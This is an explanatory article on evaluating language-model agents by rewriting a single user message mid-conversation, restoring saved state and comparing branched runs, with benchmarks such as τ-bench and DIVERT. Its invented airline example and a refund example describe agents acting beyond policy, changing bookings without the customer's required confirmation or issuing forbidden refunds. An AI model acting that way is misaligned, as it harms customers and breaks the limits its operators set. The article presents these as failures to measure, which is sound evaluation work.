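# Changing one user message and re-running the agent: how to measure how much a language-model agent depends on what the user said

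## What it means to change one user message and re-run the agent

Changing one user message and re-running the agent is a way to test AI systems that hold conversations and act on a user's behalf. An evaluator takes the record of a finished conversation, rewrites one of the user's messages, restores everything to its state just before that message, and lets the system continue from there. If the new message asks for the same thing in a different manner, any systematic change in what the system does next comes from the manner. For example, an airline's booking assistant should normally book the same flight for a rude customer as for a polite one. The method tests whether it does and measures any difference.

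An agent, in this sense, is a language model that works on a task over several steps and can use tools as well as write text. To call a tool, the model writes the name of a function and its inputs, such as a flight search with a date and two airports. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Some tools only read data, while others change it, for example by moving a booking or charging a card. A user turn is one message from the user. Between two user turns, an agent may make no tool calls or many.

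### The customer-service benchmarks

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a collection of simulated customer-service tasks that the company Sierra released in June 2024, is convenient for trying this out. No real airline or shop is involved, so an evaluator can rewind a conversation without having to restore real bookings.

Each τ-bench task comes with a database and a set of tools. For the airline version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it. A written policy sets out what the agent may do. For example, the agent may not modify a basic economy ticket. A second language model, called the user simulator, plays the customer from a private instruction sheet. The sheet describes who the customer is, what they want and sometimes what they would settle for. The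 agent doesn't see the sheet, so it has to find these things out by asking.

When the conversation ends, a program called an outcome checker decides whether the run succeeded. In τ-bench, it inspects the final state of the database and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task called for. Barres and colleagues, who built the successor to τ-bench, list further kinds of check: conditions on the final state (the customer's phone has service again), plain-language statements about the conversation, and a comparison of the agent's tool calls with the expected ones. The choice of check matters because a check on the database alone passes every run that ends in the right state, however the agent got there.

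Neither the checker nor the simulator is fully reliable. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults such as wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy or ambiguous descriptions. Barres and colleagues report that the simulator has an error rate of 40% in the retail tasks, with 12% critical errors, compared with 16% and 6% in their own telecom tasks. They attribute the improvement to giving the simulated customer tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, so that the state of a mock phone constrains what the customer can report. Such frequent simulator errors are a serious problem for a method that depends on small differences in what a user says.

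τ-bench conversations are long enough for a single message to be overlooked. A comparison table in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark about users' emotions, lists τ-bench as having roughly 30 to 50 turns per conversation and an average of three tool calls in a correct solution. In March 2026 Sierra announced τ³-bench, which extends the evaluation to knowledge and voice.

Terms differ between groups. Anthropic's engineering guidance on agent evaluations uses "trial" for one attempt at a task, "grader" for the scoring logic, and "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory" for the complete record of an attempt. A recorded run is that same record, consisting of the messages, tool calls, tool results and final outcome.

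### An invented example: moving a flight

In this invented example, a customer has a Friday economy ticket from Boston to Chicago and wants to fly on Saturday morning instead, for at most $50 extra. The airline's policy permits the change, but the agent must first state the new flight and the extra cost, then wait for a clear yes.

In turn 1 the customer asks to move the flight to Saturday, and the agent asks for the booking reference, which the customer gives in turn 2. The agent looks up the booking, searches Saturday's flights and offers two, one at 9:10 for $40 more and one at 15:30 at no extra charge. In turn 3 the customer writes, "The morning flight, please." The agent repeats the details and the price, the customer agrees in turn 4, and the agent calls the tool that changes the booking. The outcome checker finds the customer booked on the 9:10 flight with a $40 charge, which is correct.

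The evaluator takes five steps to find out whether the agent would have behaved the same way if the customer had been curt with it in turn 3.

1. Save the run. The evaluator keeps the whole recorded run together with a snapshot of the state before each user turn, including the contents of the database.
2. Choose a message and rewrite it. Turn 3 becomes the edit point, and everything before it is the prefix. The new message reads, "The morning flight. This is taking forever."
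3. Check that the task is unchanged. The customer still wants the 9:10, makes no new demand and has not yet agreed to the price, so the correct final database is the same as before. A rewrite that ended "just book it" would be a poor choice, because the customer would arguably have given the yes that the policy requires, and an agent that went ahead might be right to.
4. Continue the conversation. The evaluator restores the snapshot, inserts the impatient message and lets the agent run to the end, several times over. These are the edited branches. An equal number of unedited branches start from the same snapshot with the original message. In both sets a user simulator writes turn 4 and whatever follows, since the recorded replies may no longer fit once the agent takes another path, a problem that Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, describe for recorded sessions with coding agents.
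5. Measure the shift. Suppose the agent changes the booking without waiting for a yes in 9 of 20 edited branches and in 2 of 20 unedited ones. On this measure the behavioural shift is 45% minus 10%, or 35 percentage points.

The 2 lapses among the unedited branches are ordinary variation, which is how much the agent's behavior differs between runs when nothing has been changed. The customer could still end up on the 9:10 in all 40 branches. The outcome checker would then give both the edited and unedited branches a perfect score, and the evaluator would see the difference only by looking at the steps the agent took.

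### Why edit the middle of a conversation

The more common way to test an agent is to run the task from the beginning many times. This gives a decent estimate of how often the agent succeeds, averaged over all the ways the conversation can go, but it can't isolate the effect of any one message because both the agent's and the simulated customer's replies vary from run to run. By the third user turn, two runs may have little in common. For example, the agent may have already offered the flights in one run while it is still asking for a surname in the other.

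Telling the simulator to be impatient throughout doesn't solve this problem. The telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues do something similar with personas, one of which is a customer with little technical knowledge. This is a sensible way to test how an agent copes with such a customer. But the persona can affect every message the customer sends, and the agent responds to each one, so a difference in the final outcome could have started at any point in the conversation.

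Searching old conversations for impatient messages and looking at what came next is even worse, because customers usually get impatient for a reason. If the agent has asked for the same booking reference three times, its earlier confusion may explain both the customer's impatience and the agent's later failure. Impatience and failure would then be correlated in the data even if the agent ignored tone.

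Editing a single message mid-conversation rules out these rival explanations. Both sets of branches start from the same earlier messages, tool results and database, so any later difference comes from either the edit or chance. Repeating the branches shows how much chance contributes.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 111 people who played the board game Othello with advice from a chat assistant. Players who asked outright for the next move had about 13 times the odds of getting it as players who didn't. The paper notes that this correlation did not establish cause, so the researchers took real messages from the players, rewrote each one along a single dimension, and kept the conversation history, the board and the assistant the same. For example, they changed "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would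 be a good move now?" Over 149 pairs like this one, the share of replies that named the best move rose from 46% to 94%.

This is good evidence that the wording caused the change in the reply. It is a weaker model for the booking case because the rewrite changed what the player was asking for, which is a bigger change than one of tone, and it is normal for an assistant to answer a different question differently. The experiment also covered only the assistant's next reply, whereas an agent with tools goes on to act, and its later steps build on the earlier ones.

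Controlling this much makes the result narrow. The 35 points in the invented example apply only to one prefix, one edit point and one rewritten sentence. To generalize to impatient customers, an evaluator needs many conversations and many rewrites.

### Other ways to intervene on a run

A user message is one of several things an evaluator can change before letting a run continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a chain of cause and effect. At each step the agent is in some state (its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history), it draws an action at random from those the model might take in that state, and the environment returns a result. At the end, a function scores the outcome between 0 and 1. An intervention changes one link in the chain and lets the agent decide everything after it afresh. Because the agent's actions are partly random, the same intervention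 can lead to different outcomes, so the evaluator has to re-run the agent from that point many times to see how they vary.

Shah defines five operations, which look like this in the booking example:

| Operation | What the evaluator changes | In the invented booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw a step | Nothing; the agent decides again from the same state | The agent answers the polite turn 3 a second time |
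| Force an action | The agent's own action | The agent has to call the booking-change tool straight after turn 3 |
| Replace a tool result | What a tool returned | The flight search shows no seats on Saturday morning |
| Edit the history | The text the agent works from | Turn 3 becomes impatient |
| Swap the model | The model, from that step onward | A different model answers the polite turn 3 |

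Rewriting a user message is one way to edit the history. Others include changing the agent's instructions or one of its own earlier replies. The unedited branches correspond to the first row, redrawing, which Shah calls the null intervention because it changes nothing and shows how much the outcome varies when the agent decides again.

These operations test different things and are easy to confuse. Forcing the agent to change the booking early shows what follows from that mistake, but not what prompts it. Removing the Saturday flight changes the facts of the case, so the agent should respond differently. Swapping the model compares two agents. Siyan and colleagues changed the message while keeping the assistant fixed within each test, then repeated the whole test on four different assistants. If they had changed the message and the model together, they could not have said which was responsible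 for a difference in the results.

Shah is interested in finding the step that caused a failure. When a support agent issues a refund it should have refused, the refund often follows from a decision made one step earlier, and that decision is hard to find by reading the transcript. Shah reports that the best methods on one benchmark for this problem identify the responsible step about 14% of the time. Someone who edits a user message has already chosen where to make the change, so they only need to find out how far its effects reach.

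### Where the idea comes from

Software testers have long made small changes to an input and watched the output. "Metamorphic" tests check the relation between the two outputs, which is useful when nobody knows the right output for either input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language software with a testing method called CheckList, which has several types of test, including two that are relevant here. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output. For example, if one place name is swapped for another in a tweet to an airline, a program that rates the tweet as positive or negative should return the same rating. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the rating more positive.

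Commercial products often failed both kinds of test. Google's sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases where testers changed only a location. Its score became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases where testers added an insult.

In the same year, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed the opposite kind of edit. A contrast set is a group of small changes that experts make to one test item, usually changing the correct answer. For example, suppose a pair of pictures has a true caption saying that one of them shows two chow dogs facing each other. Changing "two" to "three" makes the caption false, and a model that still answers "true" has failed to account for the change. The paper introduced contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original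 items. It distinguishes contrast sets from adversarial examples, in which an attacker looks for a change that flips the model's answer but leaves the correct answer the same.

Both ideas carry over to the booking. Making turn 3 impatient is an invariance test, because the right outcome stays the same. Having the customer ask for the afternoon flight instead would start a contrast set, and an agent that carried on exactly as before would be wrong. The scoring is harder to carry over. CheckList and contrast sets deal with single predictions, with one input and one output, so the tester can compare two answers. An agent produces a sequence of messages and tool calls, which differs from run to run.

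Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, make the same observation about the two earlier methods and extend the approach to agents that reason in several steps. They rewrote the opening question of maths and research tasks in five ways, including paraphrasing it, reordering it and inserting an irrelevant sentence, then ran the agent from a fresh start on each version. After a paraphrase or a swap of synonyms, the agent's first action tended to stay the same, but its reasoning diverged from the original run from the second step onward, which a test of the first action alone would have missed. They edited only the opening question, so there is no earlier conversation to hold fixed and no user who replies to the agent.

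Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, present DIVERT, a system that came out of IBM Research in April 2026 and runs on the τ-bench family. DIVERT returns to a saved state partway through a run and tries a different user message there. The authors object to repeated full runs because each one uses tokens to regenerate nearly the same logins and routine questions, and because a cooperative simulator seldom produces the unusual reply that makes an agent fail. Their aim is to find the turn i where replacing the user's message uᵢ with a new message uᵢ′ that has the same intent most changes the agent's later behaviour. A language model reads the full run and chooses the turn. Choosing the most sensitive turn makes sense for finding failures with fewer tokens, which is their main purpose. It is less suitable for measuring how much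 an agent depends on its users' wording in general, because the change at a turn picked for its sensitivity will tend to overstate the change at an ordinary one.

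## Saving the run so that it can resume from any user message

DIVERT can resume from the middle of a conversation because it saves the state there during the original run, before anyone has decided which message to change. An evaluator who also wants to make that decision after the run has to know what to save.

To resume a run from a user message, the evaluator needs the database as it was at that point, as well as the transcript. The transcript is enough to restore the model, because a language model keeps nothing between calls and the software around it sends it the whole conversation at every step. But it doesn't restore the database. Suppose the customer in the invented booking sends a fifth message asking for a checked bag, and the evaluator wants to rewrite that message. By then the agent has moved the booking to the 9:10 flight and charged $40. If the evaluator pastes the transcript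 into a new session with a fresh database, the transcript will show that the booking was moved, but the database will still have the customer flying on Friday. The agent may well move the booking again and charge another $40. That error would appear in both edited and unedited branches and would have nothing to do with how the customer spoke.

### What a snapshot has to hold

Nakash and colleagues write two files for each snapshot. The larger one holds the full state in a binary format that Python can turn back into working objects. The list below gives its main contents and what would probably happen if each were left out.

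| Contents | Likely result if missing |
|---|---|
| Dialogue history, with tool calls and their results | The agent asks again for the booking reference |
| The agent's own memory, such as notes and intermediate reasoning | The agent loses a plan it never told the customer about |
| The user simulator's state | The simulated customer repeats a request or contradicts an earlier answer |
| The tools' database, with the effects of earlier calls | The booking is back on Friday |
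| The task specification | The simulator or checker works from another version of the task |
| Whose turn it is, and the current message | The software calls the agent when the customer should speak |
| Counters for steps and errors, and whether the run has ended | The branch gets more steps than the original run had left |
| The random seed | Tools with random behaviour act differently after the restart |

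The smaller file is for the evaluator to read. It records the original and rewritten messages, the turn that changed, the reason for choosing that turn, and the snapshot the branch started from. DIVERT can branch from a branch, so without the snapshot entry it would soon be hard to tell where each run came from.

An agent that works in a web browser has more state to save than this, because a half-completed form may exist only in the browser's memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, saves the whole container, the isolated package of files and running programs in which the agent works. One saved container can start several branches. Network connections don't survive saving and restoring, so the software closes them on restoration and each branch opens its own.

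Everything in the snapshot must also come from the same moment. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes while training agents, requires this of files, running programs and the model's context. It uses a checkpoint only if both the files and the running programs have been captured. The checked-bag example breaks the rule because it combines a conversation from turn 5 with a database from before turn 1.

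### Why DIVERT saves just before each user turn

Nakash and colleagues take each snapshot just before the simulator writes the customer's message. At that moment the agent has finished its tool calls and is waiting for a reply, so no booking change is half done. The original message isn't yet in the conversation or in the simulator's record of its messages, so the evaluator can insert a new one without deleting anything.

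If the snapshot were taken one moment later, the simulator's history would already contain "The morning flight, please," and the evaluator would have to remove the sentence there as well as in the conversation. Otherwise the simulated customer would continue as if it had been polite.

Saving before every user turn also lets the evaluator choose the edit point after reading the whole run. To restore, the software loads the saved state, resets the tools and their database to match, and inserts the new message. In DIVERT, inserting a message is optional, and the simulator writes a new one if the evaluator doesn't supply it. For unedited branches, which serve as the control, the evaluator should insert the recorded message word for word.

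### Loading the saved state or re-executing the record

Loading a snapshot is fast, but it doesn't show whether the snapshot was complete. The alternative is to start from the beginning and repeat every recorded action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this for agents that handle refunds, orders and stock in a simulated online shop. To reach the state just before step t, it sets up the initial state and runs the recorded actions a₁ to aₜ₋₁ in order. It compares each result with the recorded one, byte for byte, and continues only if they all match. It also stores a hash of the initial state, a short fingerprint computed from the data, and rejects an item if the program that generates the shop no longer produces a state with the same hash.

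Re-executing the recorded actions uses no model tokens, but it requires tools whose results depend only on the current state and the inputs. The simulated shop's tools were designed this way. A tool that returned the time of day, for example, would fail the comparison.

Running the tools again rebuilds the database, but not any internal notes the agent's software keeps. To rebuild those, the software has to repeat its own steps. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the whole agent system and intercept each call to a model or tool. If the request matches the recorded one in position and content, the system receives the recorded result. Otherwise, the replay stops. The tools never run in this part of the replay, so the database stays as it was, and Luan and colleagues require the evaluator to reset, isolate or restore outside state separately.

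Resuming a booking agent that has its own memory requires replaying the model's recorded replies while actually running the simulated tools. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built software that lets a tester choose which calls to replay from the record and which to run live, so that changes to an agent's code can be tested against old failures. Recording added 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible next to the 300 milliseconds they assume for a model call.

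Recorded tool results are of little use after the edit point. An impatient customer may prompt the agent to search for an evening flight that it didn't look up in the original run, so the log contains no result for that search. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a fixed list of responses is insufficient once the agent asks different questions, and recommends resetting any simulated state between attempts. Each branch therefore needs its own working copy of the database from the edit point onward.

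An evaluator can use both methods together, loading snapshots to create the branches and re-executing each recorded run once to check that the log is complete.

### Incomplete logs and missing state

Re-execution exposes a gap in the log when a tool result differs from the recorded one. For example, if the log lacks the call that moved the flight, the next lookup returns Friday instead of Saturday. Gaps that don't change any tool result are harder to detect.

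In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed 71 failed runs without calling a model. The runs came from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They compared the printed outputs, the final database, and the checker's verdict and test counts. With the settings they could reconstruct, 42 runs matched the originals on all of these. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched.

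Of the 29 runs that first failed to match, 25 failed a byte-for-byte comparison of text because their login tokens (strings that prove a user has logged in) had different expiry times. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the recorded code run anyway, 24 of the 25 reached the recorded database and verdict, and the other ran out of time. Ignoring login tokens to avoid such mismatches would be risky, because a live agent reads the text it receives and could react to it. In the remaining four runs, every printed output matched but the database did not.

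Even a matching database can leave out part of the app's state. Liu and Lu compared two reconstructions of the same run that agreed on all their checks. In each one, they logged out and then tried to add to a playlist using the run's first login token. One reconstruction accepted the request and the other rejected it. The reconstruction that rejected it had produced the same token for all 20 logins, so logging out cancelled the first token too. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, outside the database.

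Random numbers can also make a restored run differ from the original. A seed determines the whole sequence of random numbers, but not how far along it the run has got. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored each with the correct seed, and continued with a fixed script of actions in place of a model. The restored run departed from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Saving the position in the random sequence as well removed every difference.

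The two obvious checks would have missed the fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position, and the final grade didn't change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to report how often a restored run agrees with a separate reference run, which can be the live run or one rebuilt from the start. Their use of a fixed script is worth copying because it tests the restoration without variation from the model.

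If an item is missing from the snapshot, comparing edited and unedited branches is still fair as long as both start from that same snapshot, though the result describes a situation slightly different from the recorded one. The comparison is wrong if the evaluator restores the two sets of branches separately and they start from different states.

The model's random seed is the one thing the evaluator should not restore in every branch. Each branch needs a new seed because a model running on the evaluator's own machine may produce the same continuation every time it gets the same seed, which would make 20 unedited branches identical. The tools can share their random state across branches.

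### Tools with real side effects

Restoring a snapshot does not undo a sent e-mail or a card payment. If the invented airline were real, the 40 branches from turn 3 could charge the customer's card 40 times.

Many payment and booking services guard against accidental repeats by ignoring requests they have already handled, but this works only if they can recognise the repeat. *ACRFence* (2026), which studies the security of restoring agents from checkpoints, found that agents issue different tool calls after restoration and so get past this check. The evaluator might first notice the problem when an unexplained second charge appears, or when a booking service returns an error because the seat is no longer available.

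The straightforward remedy is to keep the agent away from real services, as Belayer does by confining it to a sandbox. Shah uses mock tools throughout and does not address real side effects. For systems that must use real tools, Mahale (2026) proposes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the developer label every tool in advance as pure, idempotent (safe to repeat), reversible, or unsafe. Searching for flights is pure, while e-mailing a confirmation is unsafe. During a replay, the software must refuse to run unsafe tools and log each refusal. Without the log entry, someone could mistake a branch in which the software blocked a charge for one in which the agent decided not to make it.

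Read-only tools can also cause problems if they read live data. A flight search repeated a week later may return different prices. Mahale proposes that the evaluator store what each tool read, and when, so that the branches get the same data as the original run.

### Changed models and variation at temperature 0

A company that offers a model over the internet can change it between the recording and the branches. Canale and Soulis list this among the limits of their work, noting that an evaluator can pin an open-weight model, whose files can be downloaded, but not other models. After such a change, the new model continues a conversation that the old one may have begun in a way the new one never would have. Running edited and unedited branches in the same period, in mixed order, keeps the comparison between them fair, but the results then describe the new model.

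Hosted models also vary when nobody has changed them. Identical input often gives different output, even at temperature 0. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums.

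Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order changes mainly because of varying batch sizes. A batch is the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can get slightly different scores at different times. A popular explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and add the results as they arrive, but this is not the main reason, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same answer each time.

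The differences are usually in the last digits, but as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains, they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on the new token. Mahale cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 included 80 different versions. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The agents in DIVERT's airline runs write about 4,000 tokens per conversation, so there are many points at which two runs could diverge.

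*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random choice among tokens and has no effect on rounding, so setting one doesn't prevent differences caused by rounding. An evaluator can avoid these differences by running the model locally, one request at a time and with a fixed seed, and Shah reports exact replay under those conditions. A different chip or software version can bring the differences back, so Mahale asks for a record of both.

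With a hosted model, the evaluator has to measure the variation, and Shah proposes reporting an action-match rate. The software restores the exact state before each recorded step, lets the model choose again, and counts how often it picks the recorded action. If the model chose the same tool with the same inputs at 184 of 200 steps, the rate would be 92%. Shah gives no figure, so there is no established standard for a good rate. A rate below 100% doesn't prove that the snapshot is faulty. A sudden drop from one week to the next would suggest a new model version, and a rate that is low only late in conversations would be a reason to look for missing state.

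Replaying the recorded prefix makes a run more reproducible, but the continuation can still vary, even at temperature 0. Luan and colleagues ran their agents at that temperature and checked how often a recorded failure recurred. It recurred in 68% of complete reruns and in 81% of reruns that replayed the record up to a chosen step and ran only the rest live.

### What branching saves

Nakash and colleagues measured how many tokens branching saves on the airline tasks, where a full run uses 5,763.52 on average. The agent writes 4,068.86 of these and the simulator writes the rest. With DIVERT, the agent's average falls 19.6%, to 3,272.96, but each branch adds 429.52 tokens for choosing the turn and writing three candidate messages.

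| Average per branch, airline tasks | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Agent tokens saved | 795.90 |
| Simulator and other evaluation tokens saved | 563.56 |
| Cost of choosing the turn | −103.48 |
| Cost of three candidate messages, at 108.68 each | −326.04 |
| Net saving | 929.94 |

The net saving is only about 16% of a full run because each branch still has to generate everything after the edit point. A later edit point would save more. The overhead cancels nearly a third of the gross saving in tokens but very little of the saving in money, since a cheap model can do that work. Nakash and colleagues put the overhead at 0.2% of the cost of the agent's own tokens, priced at $10 per million.

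In DIVERT, every branch gets a new message, so every branch adds the overhead. If an evaluator runs 20 edited branches from one rewritten message, the overhead occurs only once, and the unedited branches add none.

These counts cover the tokens that the agent and simulator write. The model must still read the prefix in every branch. Some servers can shorten that work by keeping the intermediate results for text they have already processed, but they can reuse those results only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens. Separate full runs can almost never reuse them, because one different word near the start ends the match. Nakash and colleagues found that exact shared prefixes made up only 0.5% to 0.6% of tokens in such runs, compared with 34.80% for airline tasks, 42.50% for retail and 58.35% for telecom in branches from a snapshot. These percentages indicate how much work a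 cache could reuse. The study did not measure speed or memory use, which depend on the server.

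## Choosing the message to change and writing its replacement

An evaluator who saves a snapshot before every user turn can start branches from any of them, but still has to choose which message to change and what to replace it with. For the same agent, choosing the most sensitive moment in a conversation and the harshest rewrite will produce a larger shift than choosing both at random.

### Where to make the edit

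Testing every user turn in order is the most informative approach because it shows how the agent's sensitivity varies along the conversation. It also requires the most branches. With 20 edited and 20 unedited branches per turn, a conversation with six user turns takes 240. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with the assistant's messages instead of the user's. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when the user revealed a task piece by piece than when it got the whole task at once. One at a time, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages as recorded, and scored the new final answer. This produced 1,440 usable branches.

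Picking a turn at random takes much less computation and still gives a fair estimate of the average if there are enough conversations. However, the evaluator has to decide how to draw the turn. Drawing from a pool of all user turns gives a 40-turn conversation ten times the weight of a 4-turn one, while drawing a conversation first and then a turn within it weights them equally. Li and colleagues found that replacing a reply raised the final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.148 when every conversation counted equally and 0.110 when every branch did.

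A random draw will sometimes pick a message with little to rewrite, such as turn 2 of the invented booking, where the customer only gives a reference number. An evaluator can leave such turns out, but should decide whether to do so before seeing any results.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know whether the customer's last message triggered something the agent did, such as charging a card without clear consent. The evaluator then edits the user message just before that action. For instance, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, edited the message before the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern.

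This rule is good for diagnosis, but the evaluator has selected a moment when the agent misbehaved, which may partly have been bad luck. Suppose the agent skips the confirmation in 10% of runs from some point, and the evaluator picks one of those runs. About 90% of fresh continuations will look better than the recorded run, even if the rewrite does nothing. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing edited branches with fresh unedited ones. Li and colleagues, who also selected conversations that went badly, added this control for 40 conversations with one of their models. Replacing a reply still helped, by 0.085 on average, but 35 of the 219 branches did worse than their unedited counterparts.

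### Asking a language model which turn matters most

DIVERT leaves the choice of turn to a language model. Nakash and colleagues write the aim as

i* = argmaxᵢ Δ(agent behaviour | uᵢ → uᵢ′), subject to intent preservation

As before, uᵢ is the user's message at turn i and uᵢ′ is its replacement. Δ is the resulting change in what the agent does, and "argmax" means the value of i that makes Δ largest.

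DIVERT has a language model predict this maximum from the conversation instead of computing it. Computing it would require branches from every turn for every replacement worth considering, and the method is meant to save branches. The model has to predict the effect of uᵢ′ before anyone has written it. The formula also doesn't specify what kind of difference Δ measures, so a model could reasonably take it to mean a different final booking or just a different conversation.

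The prompt contains the simulated user's instructions, the full conversation with numbered turns and tool calls, and a list of eligible turns. The model's task is to pick the user turn where a change faithful to the user's intent would most alter the agent's response. It returns a short reason and a turn number. Because it runs at temperature 0.7, repeated requests about the same conversation can return different turns. If the software can't find a number in the answer, or the call fails, it uses the previous user turn.

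It is hard to say how good the guesses are. The ablation in the DIVERT paper, which adds the system's parts one at a time, compares branching from the chosen turns with full reruns, and a gain over reruns doesn't show that the model found the most sensitive turn. Earlier work cited in *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it did. Researchers tried to identify the wording on which a model would do worst, and neither the model's own preference nor several statistical measures could do it reliably. A simple rule based on position may not help either, since Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.005) between the effect of replacing a reply and its distance from the final request. There also wasn't always a single decisive reply. At least one replacement helped in 151 of their 237 conversations, and more than one helped in 100 of those.

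### The average, the worst case and the share of turns

Suppose the invented customer asks for a checked bag in turn 5 and accepts its price in turn 6. The evaluator writes an impatient version of each message, runs enough branches to make chance negligible, and measures how much more often the agent then changes or charges something without a clear yes from the customer.

| User turn edited | Effect of impatience (percentage points) |
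|---|---|
| 1. Asks to move the flight | −10 |
| 2. Gives the booking reference | 0 |
| 3. Picks the morning flight | +35 |
| 4. Agrees to the price | 0 |
| 5. Asks for a checked bag | +20 |
| 6. Accepts the price of the bag | 0 |

One impatient message has a mean effect of 45 ÷ 6, or 7.5 points. The worst case is 35 points, and 3 of the 6 turns (50%) show any effect. In the mean, the extra care after turn 1 cancels some of the harm elsewhere. Ignoring the signs, the average change is 10.8 points.

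The figures from Li and colleagues show a similar gap in real data. With conversations weighted equally, replacing a reply helped at 31.5% of positions, made no difference at 57.6% and hurt at 10.8%. Yet 63.7% of conversations had at least one position where it helped. Quoted alone, the last figure greatly overstates how sensitive the models were to any given reply.

Researchers should therefore not report the result of a search for the worst message as average sensitivity. DIVERT searches twice, first for the turn where a change should matter most and then for the least similar of several replacements. In the table above, a perfect search would always return turn 3 and an effect of 35 points, nearly five times the mean. A report could correctly say that impatience at turn 3 raised the rate of unconfirmed changes by 35 points, but not that impatient customers raise it by that much in general.

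The largest measured effect also tends to grow with the number of turns tested, even when no turn has a real effect. Suppose impatience had no effect at any of the six turns, and the agent lapsed in 10% of all branches. With 20 edited and 20 unedited branches per turn, each measured difference would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20), or about 9.5 percentage points. The largest of six such differences is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above zero, so noise alone would typically lead the evaluator to report an effect of about 12 points at the worst turn.

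The remedy is to find the worst turn with one set of branches and measure its effect with a fresh set. Li and colleagues did something similar for 60 conversations. They took the replacement with the largest effect in each conversation and ran it twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 replacements were classified the same way (helpful, harmful or no change) in all three runs.

Both the average and the worst-case result are worth reporting, under separate names. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across versions of a prompt as a separate measure. On one sentiment task, the gap was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters. An airline deciding whether to let an agent charge cards unsupervised would want to know the worst case. The average is more useful for predicting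 how many customers will have trouble next month, ideally weighted by how often customers send messages like the rewritten ones.

### What a rewrite can alter

An edit can change the look of a message, its wording, its tone, the information in it, or the kind of request it makes. For turn 3, "The morning flight, please," the options might be:

| What changes | Possible rewrite | Question it answers |
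|---|---|---|
| Layout | "the morning flight please" | Does the agent react to typing habits? |
| Wording | "I'll take the morning departure, please." | Would a synonym have led somewhere else? |
| Tone or pressure | "The morning flight. This is taking forever." | Do curt or hurried customers get different treatment? |
| Information volunteered | "The 9:10 for $40 more, please." | Does the agent use what it already knows? |
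| Information withheld | "The Saturday one, please." | Does the agent notice a gap and ask? |
| Kind of request | "Would the morning flight be a good choice?" | Does the agent treat a question as an order? |

A change in the agent's behaviour means something different in each row. An agent probably has no good reason to book differently because a customer skipped a capital letter. But "The Saturday one" fits both flights on offer, so the agent should ask which one the customer means. The customer still wants the 9:10, so the correct final booking is the same, but the correct next step has changed.

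Evaluators who withhold information have to allow for the agent asking for it. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the scoring so that the agent must ask for a missing detail before the simulated user supplies it. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user the original goal along with the faulty request, so that it can steer the agent back to that goal when asked. The faults in *DRIFT-BENCH* fall into four groups: intention, premise, parameter and expression. Only faults of expression, such as an ambiguous phrase, concern how the user words the request. The others change the goal, the background assumptions or specific values, so an evaluator studying the effect of wording shouldn't use the whole set.

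The type of change that does the most harm depends on the tasks. Xu and colleagues removed, added or falsified information in four places, including the user's message and the written procedures the agent must follow. On Toolathlon, a set of tasks across ordinary software applications, removing information from the user's message did by far the most harm. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, changes to the procedures did more harm.

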